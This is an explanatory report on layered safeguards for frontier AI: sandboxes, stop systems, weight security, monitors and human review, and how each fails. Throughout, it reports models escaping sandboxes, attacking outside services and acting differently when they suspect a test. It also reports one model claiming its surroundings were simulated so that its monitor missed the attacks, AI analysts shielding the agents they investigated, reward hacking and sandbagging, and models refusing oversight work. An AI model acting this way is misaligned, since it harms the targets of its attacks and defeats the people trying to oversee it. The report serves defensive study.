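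The institute then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately, the same model often answered that attacking would be harmful, so a questionnaire about right and wrong would have been falsely reassuring. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

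These were not isolated cases. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described scrutiny of OpenAI and other leading developers after their models escaped safeguards and sandboxes during testing. It would make sense to require a check before any dangerous capability test begins, with isolation and monitoring chosen for the ability the model might have rather than the ability its developer expects to find.

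### What a round of tests consumes

Computing is the most visible cost of testing. If Astra and Sol each attempted all of the 54,000 Codex tasks, that simulation alone took more than 108,000 runs, and OpenAI would have to repeat at least half of them for the next model. Testing an Astra model as an agent also presumably takes about a fifth more computing now that OpenAI monitors all such work.

Expert time can cost more than the runs. If an automated monitor flagged 1% of 54,000 sessions and a specialist spent half an hour on each flagged session, the review would take 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks for one person. Closer examination is much more expensive. The AI analysis in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident cost about $300 per transcript, which would come to about $16 million for 54,000 sessions. The real figure should be lower because ordinary coding sessions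 are probably far shorter than those transcripts, but the expense explains why developers examine only a selection so closely.

Testing also takes time, which extra spending can't always reduce. OpenAI took at least two weeks to confirm that Astra was "Critical" after first finding evidence that it might be. The company rejected GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, so an investigation of that length would take up more than half of the interval between two versions. More processors can shorten an automated test, but they do little to speed up a laboratory study in which people carry out the experiments by hand. If such a study took three months, the developer might have replaced the model before the results arrived.

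## Limiting who can use a model and what it can reach

An access limit can protect people from behaviour that tests missed, because it works without anyone predicting what a model will do. For example, a model with no route to the internet can't attack a website, even if its developer never suspected it might try.

Developers limit who may use a model, what the model can touch while it works, and who can copy it. These limits prevent different harms, and each leaves some protection if every other layer fails:

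| Limit | Main harm it prevents | What remains if every other layer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model | Misuse by strangers | People without an approved account still can't use it, but an approved user can get anything it is able to provide |
| What the model can touch | Damage from the model's own actions | The model can damage only what is inside its environment, but it can still give its user a dangerous answer |
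| Who can copy the model | Use of the model outside the developer's safeguards | The developer can still switch off every copy, but this does not undo earlier harm |

OpenAI published an account in November 2026 of how it combines such limits with its other safeguards. The balance changes as a model moves towards release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed summary in Japanese:

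| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | The internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | A much wider range of users, tasks and environments | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

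OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Models at this stage may not have finished their safety training, and they take huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually. Researchers also use models in larger groups than customers normally would. OpenAI gives the example of a team of 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Models can be trained without internet access, but a model that never leaves isolation is of little use to staff or customers, so the other layers have to prevent more of the harm later on.

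### Staged release and vetted users

OpenAI gives a model to its staff before its customers. It first tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor, then makes the model available outside an isolated environment, for example in a version of ChatGPT for employees. How the model behaves in employees' daily work informs the decision on public release. Employees are subject to the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons as the public. Those who use Codex must normally use Auto-Review as well, which checks for risky actions and refers them back to the user.

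This stage limits how many people a bad model can affect. OpenAI could therefore suspend the long-running model described earlier without disrupting any customers.

The rarer the failure a developer wants to find, the longer the stage should last. If 1,000 employees each gave the model 20 tasks a day, they would need 15 working days to reach the 300,000 tasks calculated earlier for a failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks. They would be much less likely to discover how well the safeguards resist misuse, because few employees try to misuse their own company's model.

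Some customers have a good reason to ask for what the classifiers block. A specialist who tests a company's defences may need the same information as someone planning to break in. OpenAI's programme for such users began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and now takes applications under the name Daybreak. Its premise, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), is that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". A similar arrangement covers Rosalind, a model for the life sciences.

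Individuals can qualify for OpenAI's cyber programme by verifying their identity, and companies can request access for a team, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Members who provide further proof that they work in cyber defence can apply for higher tiers. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* requires additional identification and information about the applicant's professional use. In April, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer legitimate security requests.

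Even approved users may not steal data, create or deploy malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber*, and automated classifiers look for signs of suspicious activity. Customers also have a financial reason to guard their accounts. If someone uses a customer's approved credentials in breach of the programme's terms, the customer must cover the resulting claims against OpenAI, without the usual limits on the customer's liability. OpenAI exempts government bodies that cannot legally agree to this.

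OpenAI does not expect identity checks to prevent all misuse. Like any other layer, vetting misses some bad actors and flags some honest people. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of them with bad intentions, and vetting catches 90% of those 100 but also rejects 5% of the honest applicants. It would then admit 10 bad applicants and turn away 495 honest ones. Vetting probably rejects honest students and freelancers more often, because they have no employer to vouch for them. People who never apply can also lose out. OpenAI warns that its cyber safeguards may affect legitimate developers and security professionals while it adjusts them.

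For misuse that gets through, OpenAI relies on AI agents and people to look for harmful users afterwards. These investigators can combine evidence from several accounts, which a classifier reading one conversation cannot do.

### Isolation and narrow permissions

Vetting users does not stop a model from causing harm while it works for an honest user, so the developer also has to restrict the model itself. An agent that only needs to read a folder should not have permission to delete it, and one that only needs to run a calculation should have no connection to anything else.

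OpenAI rebuilt its research environment after its models broke into Hugging Face and four other services in July, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Research models now work behind three barriers. The first is a sandbox. The second is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates the model's work from the real computer underneath. The third is a boundary around the whole cluster of computers, which blocks the cluster's connection to the internet.

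According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the barriers are meant to ensure that one compromised workload or supporting service does not, by itself, open a way to the internet or to other internal networks. The company also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active even when nobody needs them.

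OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls part of this work "building an offline world". A model can't practise web search offline unless engineers provide a substitute for the web, so isolation creates work even when nothing goes wrong.

OpenAI tests the barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. These red-teaming agents found ways past some of the barriers, and the company resumed frontier training with stronger defences. This test is more demanding than a checklist, but it only shows how well the barriers hold against OpenAI's current models. The company has to repeat it for each stronger model, preferably before that model starts work inside the barriers.

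On 20 September, an agent in training gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work after about two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. The July evaluations had no such monitoring, so the September case is good evidence for putting a monitor behind a barrier that engineers believe is sound.

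Isolation also depends on everyone who runs the model. In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system because an outside testing company had misconfigured its environment, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). A developer that shares an unreleased model with testers therefore needs to check their isolation as well as its own.

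Once OpenAI's staff start using a model for ordinary work, its actions can directly affect the systems the company uses to develop and run its products. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. It monitors especially for agents that copy data out of the company or send confidential information to an unauthorised destination.

Stronger isolation slows research. Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters on any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Engineers soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. In mid-August, OpenAI still had a significant number of Astra workloads to move to the new environments and was moving safety and alignment work first. The company has quantified the computing cost of its monitoring but not the effect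 of these delays on research.

### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

When isolation fails, the developer needs a quick way to stop the model. On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for tracking and stopping its research workloads. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

Control Room stops a job by withdrawing its permission to run the model, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a report in Chinese. A monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identification number, and Control Room marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks its permission and rejects the request. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

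Because the check happens where the model runs, it works even if the researcher who wrote the job forgot to include a stop function. Control Room also "fails closed", meaning that if it breaks down or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on it until the service returns. This protects against an attacker, or a model, that disables the stop system before doing anything else. However, a fault in Control Room also halts harmless research. If the system worked 99.9% of the time, these stoppages would total almost nine hours a year.

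Deciding sooner can matter more than making the switch faster, because the 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automated monitor decides to stop the job. At one step every five seconds, an agent would take seven more steps in that time, and a team of 10,000 agents would take 70,000. In the two and a half hours in September, a single agent could have taken about 1,800 steps.

OpenAI has automated some of these decisions. If its monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet, the system stops the work and alerts the security team at the same time. Under the company's September training guidelines, a training run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The company should also have a plan to pause all affected runs when it discovers a new problem, such as a security flaw, that could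 invalidate its safety argument.

Control Room covers every research workload that runs a model. It must fail closed for all research with frontier models, and OpenAI is extending that requirement to other research. The models that customers use run on a more centralised system, which OpenAI says it can already shut down in an emergency. Shutting down a model can't undo what it has already done. It also does not necessarily stop a program that the model has started, so the sandbox around that program still matters. Nor can it stop a copy of the model on someone else's computers.

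### Who can copy the model

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored as a very large file. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model without an account, classifiers, logs or a stop system. They can also train it further to remove its refusals. Theft of the weights is therefore a common-cause failure that defeats most other layers at once.

Developers can make a model's weights harder to steal by restricting who has access to the file that contains them, encrypting it when it is not in use, and limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold it. Limiting the transfer speed helps because the file is so large. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up a terabyte. A connection that sends a gigabyte per second could transfer it in about 17 minutes. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at a megabyte per second, the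 same transfer would take more than 11 days, which gives the security team far more time to notice. The cap also slows down employees who need to move large files off those computers.

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Securing the weights does not prevent this, because the competitor can get the answers through the ordinary service. OpenAI treats distillation as a form of misuse and looks for it when investigating user accounts.

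METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found commitments to secure model weights in 11 companies' published policies and capability thresholds in nine. The security commitments don't show how well any of the companies would withstand a determined thief.

Companies rarely publish the cost of securing model weights, but parts of it are easy to estimate. Keeping one security post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time employees before allowing for holidays and illness. With that allowance, a desk with two people on duty would need about ten. The developer may also need separate computers for its most sensitive work, which can't be used for other jobs when that work is finished. Lost research time could easily cost more than the guards. If 500 researchers each spent an extra 15 minutes a day on access checks, the company would lose the equivalent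 of about 16 full-time researchers.

### When access limits and classifiers fail together

Access limits complement classifiers well because they rely on different information. Classifiers analyze text, while identity checks use documents and network boundaries filter data by destination. An access limit and a classifier should therefore usually fail more independently than two classifiers trained on similar examples.

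A stolen account can break this independence, especially if the developer has relaxed the classifiers for its owner, because the thief then gets past the identity check and also faces a weaker classifier. Suppose only approved accounts can use a model, and 20 out of 1,000 would-be attackers get control of an approved account. If the classifier misses 5% of harmful requests, about one of the 20 will get an answer on the first try. If the developer has relaxed it for approved users so that it misses half, about ten will. A developer can reduce this risk by asking for fresh proof of identity before especially dangerous work, or by watching for a sudden change in how someone uses their account.

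Insiders are harder to guard against. An employee may have a genuine account, know which requests attract attention, and have permission to change the classifier or run the model without it. Requiring a second person to approve such changes helps, unless the two collude. An AI agent used internally raises the same problem, since it can have access to the source code of the safeguards that apply to it.

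Layers can also depend on the same equipment. If a sandbox and its monitor both rely on one login system, a fault in that system may open the sandbox and stop the monitor from working. Sharing a service also makes two sandboxes less separate. OpenAI's decision to remove shared services addresses this directly and may improve its protection more than adding another barrier that depends on the same services would.

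### What is lost when a developer releases the weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Researchers can then examine a model closely, and a hospital can run it on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. A service that the developer controls cannot fully provide these benefits.

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up every layer that depends on its own computers. It can no longer check who is using the model, limit which tools they connect to it, read the logs, close an account or stop a run. It can publish a classifier alongside the weights, and many responsible users will install it, but someone with bad intentions can leave it out. If the developer later releases a safer version, people who have already downloaded the old one can keep using it.

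The remaining protection is mostly the model's own training, which others can change. Filtering dangerous content out of the original training data, one of the five safeguards that GovAI surveyed, may last longer than trained refusals because the model never learned the content. Someone who has that content could still train the model on it. Layers outside the developer's control also remain, such as restrictions on the materials for a biological weapon.

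A developer can still stage the release by first offering the model through its own service for several months, watching how people use it, and publishing the weights only if the results are reassuring. Those results would come from a model with the service's safeguards around it, so the developer also needs to test the model without those safeguards and after the kind of further training a malicious user might attempt.

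## Human review and its limits

Almost every layer described so far depends on a person at some point. Someone reads the alerts, weighs the test results or decides whether an applicant may use the model. These people do four different jobs:

| Role | What the person sees | When they act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving actions beforehand | Every action that needs permission | Before any harm | Attention fades with repetition |
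| Judging flagged cases | Only what a monitor flags | During or after the session | They never see what the monitor missed |
| Auditing random samples | A small share of everything | Afterwards | Rare harm seldom turns up in the sample |
| Deciding on release or shutdown | A few decisions, each with a lot of evidence | Before release or in an emergency | They rely on other people's reports and may be under commercial pressure |

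Darapaneni and colleagues use common names for some of these roles. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in for exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. A reviewer over the loop can cover far more cases but notices harm to any one person late. The people who take over after OpenAI's automated escalation stages are on the loop.

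Random audits can reveal what a monitor misses, because the sample includes sessions that the monitor passed. But like tests, they need very large samples to find rare failures. If one session in 100,000 is harmful, a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of the 300,000 sessions calculated earlier would need about 25 years of full-time work. Random audits are therefore much better at measuring common problems than at finding rare ones.

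### How much work a monitor creates

Suppose an agent service runs a million sessions a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, so the number of alerts is

10 × 0.9 + 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 9 + 1,000 = 1,009

At ten minutes each, these alerts take 168 hours to review, a day's work for 21 people. Nearly all of that time is spent on false alarms. If the monitor caught all ten harmful sessions, review would take only ten minutes longer, whereas a false alarm rate of 0.2% would add 167 hours.

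The developer can put a second automated check between the monitor and the reviewers. If it keeps 95% of the real cases and removes 95% of the false alarms, the figures change as follows:

| | Monitor alone | Monitor and second check |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per day | 1,009 | 59 |
| Review time | 168 hours | 10 hours |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 15% |
| Harmful sessions that never reach a person | 1 | 1.45 |

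The second check raises the miss rate before human review from 10% to 14.5%. The reviewers may still find more harmful sessions than before, because people are bad at spotting things that rarely appear. An essay by Voss describes an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe published in Nature in 2005, in which trained observers searched images for a target. They missed about 7% of targets when targets were common and at least 30% when targets were rare, even if the researchers had warned them about the effect.

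Suppose reviewers miss 30% of real cases when one alert in 112 is real, and 15% when one in seven is. They would find 6.3 harmful sessions a day with the monitor alone, and 7.3 with the second check, in a seventeenth of the time. Reading a transcript differs from searching an image, so the real gain could be smaller. But the developer could also use some of the saved time to examine each alert more closely. Spending an hour on each of the 59 alerts would still take only about a third of the original 168 hours.

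Hospitals have a similar problem. According to Voss, between 85% and 99% of clinical monitor alarms are false or need no action, and nurses stop responding to them. Without the second check, 99% of the alerts in the example would be false.

### Trusting the machine's advice

A reviewer usually sees a case alongside a monitor's score or summary, and may accept that output without checking it. Relying too much on automated output is called automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. A reviewer makes an error of commission by closing a real alert because an AI summary labelled it harmless, and an error of omission by reading only the highlighted part of a transcript and missing something worse further down.

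Researchers can measure errors of commission by asking people for a judgement before and after they see the system's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes a measure that counts cases in which someone changes a right answer to the system's wrong one. The measure leaves out people who would have been wrong without the advice.

Small amounts of extra effort seem to affect how well people review AI output. Bengio and colleagues report a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. If closing an alert takes one click and escalating it takes a written report, a developer should expect its reviewers to close too many alerts.

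Advice can also fail to help even when people pay attention to it. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, described by Darapaneni and colleagues, participants read the files of people awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it increased the racial disparity in those decisions. However, the influence of advice may fade. Judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but later gradually returned to their previous practice.

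Laboratory experiments may exaggerate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. Studies that gave experts realistic work found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four that found none were of this kind. But experts can still be misled. Darapaneni and colleagues cite a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. A trained investigator with ten minutes for each alert is probably less prone to the bias than most of the experimental subjects, but a software engineer in a hurry to dismiss a pop-up may not be.

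Some changes to the reviewer's screen can reduce over-reliance on the AI. According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they have to decide before they see it. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than doing the task alone. A monitor's explanation should therefore point to the exact command that triggered the alert, so that the reviewer can check it. Asking people to decide first takes more work, because they have to do the whole task themselves, so it makes more sense for 59 alerts a day than for 1,009.

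### Approval fatigue

Coding agents ask for human decisions far more often than most systems do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and the newsletter Resilient Cyber took this as evidence that human approval was not working as a safeguard. The figure had reached 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

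A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most commands are harmless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of requests. To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run.

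The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while an automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic also counted the cases in which the two disagreed, which makes it possible to work out how much protection they would give as two layers:

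| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The automated check alone missed 116 commands (11.0%). If either the check or the tester could block a command, 110 (10.4%) would still have got through, so adding human approval of every request would have cut the miss rate by just over half a percentage point. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Some commands may therefore be hard for both to recognise, although this comparison rests on only six cases.

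Anthropic was promoting the automated check, and the testers had no code of their own to lose, so these results may understate how careful people are with their own work. The results also cover only dangerous commands, so they do not measure how often the testers or the check would have stopped a harmless one.

Evidence from real use points the same way but is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, the agent had done something at least as serious as deleting records from a live database without the user explicitly asking, compared with 2.4% of the sessions with the automated check. Users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

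By June, 62% of users had also at some point turned off approval requests entirely or told the program to stop asking about a whole class of commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests off. An approval step catches nothing when it is switched off, so adding more requests may reduce safety if it leads more users to turn them off.

When Claude Code showed people a plan for a whole piece of work, they rejected 39% of the plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. They probably rejected many plans over taste rather than safety, but they must at least have read them. A developer that wants people to use their judgement about what an agent does will get more of that judgement by asking them once about the plan than by asking 50 times about individual commands.

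The automated check has been Anthropic's default for many users since August. When it blocks a risky action, the agent has to find another way. The check brings in the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems.

### Using AI to help the reviewers

People can also have an AI read the transcripts for them. Hall and Thompson tested how well this works on MALT, a dataset of agent transcripts that METR (2025) built to check its own monitors. People had labelled some of the transcripts as reward hacking or sandbagging and confirmed others as harmless, so Hall and Thompson could compare the AI's verdicts with human ones. Most of the sandbagging was artificial. Researchers had told a model to sabotage its task and then edited that instruction out of its reasoning.

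Hall and Thompson gave the transcripts to five models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best of them caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. A different prompt might have avoided the refusals, but developers should check for them before using a model for oversight.

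An AI auditor with a 5% false alarm rate can't be the only filter in front of human reviewers. If it read all million sessions in the earlier example, it would raise 50,000 false alarms a day, which would take people more than 8,300 hours to review. If it checked only the monitor's 1,009 alerts, it would leave about 50 false ones, as the example assumed. The real number would probably be higher, because sessions the monitor has wrongly flagged are likely to be harder to judge than average.

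Hall and Thompson conclude that the AI auditors they tested are not good enough where somebody must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common a problem is. The estimate works because an auditor's errors can be subtracted:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

If an auditor catches 80% of harmful sessions, has a 5% false alarm rate, and flags 8% of all sessions, the true share of harmful sessions is (8 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 4%. This estimate doesn't require identifying which sessions were harmful. The method is unreliable for very rare harm. With ten harmful sessions in a million, the auditor would flag 5.00075% of sessions, and even a small error in the assumed false alarm rate would outweigh the 0.00075-point difference.

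An AI reviewer may also be misled by the same bad reasoning as the agent it reviews. Anthropic found this when it tested one of its monitors on records of incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during security tests. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were only a simulation. The monitor, built on another Claude model, accepted this and flagged only about 1% of the actions. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left only the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%.

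Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would not solve the problem. In another of the incidents, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model's reasoning described the harm the model was causing. Running the monitor twice on each session, once with the reasoning and once without, would have caught both incidents, but at roughly double the cost and with more false alarms.

METR had similar trouble when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to help investigate the Hugging Face incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. One analyst did not make clear that an agent had used stolen credentials maliciously. A second analyst, asked to look again, said the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the action.

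Both analysts were the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the second offered little independent protection. The model had also taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators. Its work was difficult to check because the analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand. Even so, METR thinks it could not have done the investigation in the time available without them. AI auditors can help a few people cover much more, but someone still has to check a sample of the findings against the original records.

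### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in employment, education and migration. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The supplier has to enable the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

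- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override it
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

Stricter rules apply to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. As with automated layers, the second person adds less if both make the same mistakes, which is likely when they look at the same blurred photograph and know that the software has already found a match.

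These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but an amending law postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

Human oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after a supplier has met the EU AI Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these requirements, which include risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity. The overseer therefore has to deal with whatever the earlier layers missed. Yet Article 14 sets no limit on how many cases one person may handle or how many errors they may miss. Requiring people to remain aware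 of automation bias may also achieve little, since observers in Wolfe's experiments kept missing rare targets after a warning.

### When human approval adds protection

Human approval can make a system look safer than it is. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes one specialist's complaint that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". Approval can also protect the company more than the public. Suppose a firm has an employee approve 200 of an agent's actions a day, at a few seconds each, and one of them deletes a customer's database. The firm can truthfully say that a trained person authorised the deletion. The employee takes the blame, although most people would have done the same, as 86% of Anthropic's testers did. In Reason's terms, the employee's click was the active failure, and the impossible workload was a latent one. As long as the blame stops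 with the employee, the firm has less reason to pay for a better monitor.

Somebody still has to answer for a decision, and people may take more care when they know they will have to. Bengio and colleagues report that automation bias appears to vary with accountability. But accountability can improve a decision only if the person had a real chance to make a different one. The people at OpenAI who rejected GPT-6.1 Astra had that chance, because they had evidence from internal testing and could stop the release.

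Reviewers of individual cases need few enough cases to give each one proper attention. More time for each case may help, but the evidence is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites some research in which people under time pressure relied more on automation and other research in which they relied on it less. Reviewers also need the right information. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that people who review a system's overall performance need a record of its actions, not only its predictions.

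A reviewer who reaches the right answer also needs the authority to act on it, which is easy to overlook. In October 2025, an AI system at a high school in Baltimore County mistook a student's bag of Doritos for a gun. Staff checked the camera footage, saw the mistake and cancelled the alert within about two minutes, according to Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*. But nobody had made sure that a cancelled alert would stop the police. They came anyway, some with their guns drawn, according to a lawsuit by four students. An official inspector later found that the school had failed in how it delegated authority and that the principal had apparently never been trained on the system.

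## How the whole arrangement is tested

The problem in Baltimore County arose after the staff cancelled the alert, so no test of the cameras or of the staff's judgement would have revealed it.

OpenAI had a similar gap before its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. A test of that tool alone would have counted the June alert as a success. When an agent in training reached the internet in September, detection and human review were fast enough that it could have been expected to be stopped within about half an hour, but stopping it took two and a half hours.

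Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish component failures, in which a part breaks, from system failures, in which parts that work as intended interact in a way nobody foresaw. Their examples of system failures include Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, though some of these failures also involved a faulty part. They think system failures often result from drawing the boundary of the system too narrowly. For an AI monitor, the boundary should include the on-call engineer who receives its alerts.

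The share of harmful cases that an arrangement of this kind stops is roughly

covered × flagged × kept × recognised × stopped in time

Here "covered" is the share of harmful cases that happen where a monitor is running, and each later term is a share of the cases that remain. "Kept" cases are those that later filters don't discard, and "recognised" cases are those that reviewers judge correctly. With values of 90%, 95%, 90%, 85% and 90%, the arrangement stops only 59% of harmful cases. In the July evaluations, coverage was zero for the monitors of agents' behaviour, so their quality made no difference. EconoTimes reported in November that OpenAI now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools.

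### Switching layers off one at a time

A developer can find out what a layer contributes by running the same attacks against the complete stack and then against the stack without that layer. This requires a test copy of the service, because nobody should remove a safeguard from the live one for a test.

Anthropic did the reverse in 2025, adding its layers one at a time. The rate of harmful answers fell from 14% to 2% with the input classifier, then to 0.5% when the output classifier was added. The order affects how large each classifier's contribution appears, so these figures don't establish that the input classifier was eight times as useful. If the output classifier alone would also have reached 2%, whichever came first would have appeared to reduce the rate by 12 percentage points and the second by 1.5. In that case, removing either one from the finished pair would raise the rate by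 1.5 points.

Removing one layer at a time can also mislead. If two layers catch exactly the same cases, removing either one changes nothing, and a developer looking for savings might decide that both are worthless. Removing both at once would correct that mistake. A stack of seven safeguards, like the one Alotaibi and Ahmed studied, has 21 pairs and 128 combinations, so testing every combination takes a lot of work. It makes sense to start with the pairs that share a model, training data or a login system.

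A developer should also test a realistic failure by crashing a layer without warning. This shows whether anybody notices and whether a system designed to fail closed actually does.

### Replays, planted cases and audits

OpenAI's October 2026 account of its internal monitoring lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming. Each method makes up for a weakness in the others.

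In a replay, engineers feed the record of a real incident to the current monitors and note which one raises an alarm first, and when. They can repeat this with little effort after every change, and the harm in the record is real. But a developer has records only of incidents that somebody noticed. Withholding some of these records from the engineers who build the monitors would avoid the hindsight that weakened OpenAI's earlier replays. The recorded agent also can't react to a block, so a replay may show that a block would have come at step 40, but not whether the agent would then have found another way.

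Planted cases can also test the human reviewers. The developer inserts simulated attacks into the ordinary flow of work, without telling the reviewers which they are, and follows each one to the end. Suppose the first monitor flags 285 of 300 planted cases, later filters pass 240 of those to a reviewer, and the reviewers act correctly on 204. The developer could accurately report that its monitor catches 95% of attacks, but the arrangement as a whole misses 32%, which is the figure that matters to people outside the company.

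Even a perfect score has limits. If all 300 planted cases led to the right response, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1%, by the same arithmetic as for rare failures in model tests. Simulated attacks may also be easier to recognise than real ones. Planting them makes harmful cases less rare, and the observers in Wolfe's experiments found more targets when targets were common, so the reviewers will probably do better during the test than they would without it. (That is also an argument for never ending the test.)

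Replays and planted cases cover only harm that somebody has already seen or imagined. An audit of ordinary traffic can find other harm, but a purely random sample seldom includes rare cases. Suppose a monitor misses one harmful session among a million in a day. A random sample of 1,000 sessions has a 0.1% chance of including it. If there is an even chance that the missed session is among the 10,000 that scored just below the alarm threshold, a random sample of 1,000 from that group has a 5% chance. Auditors should still take part of their sample from the remaining traffic, because a harmful session that every monitor scores very low will be there.

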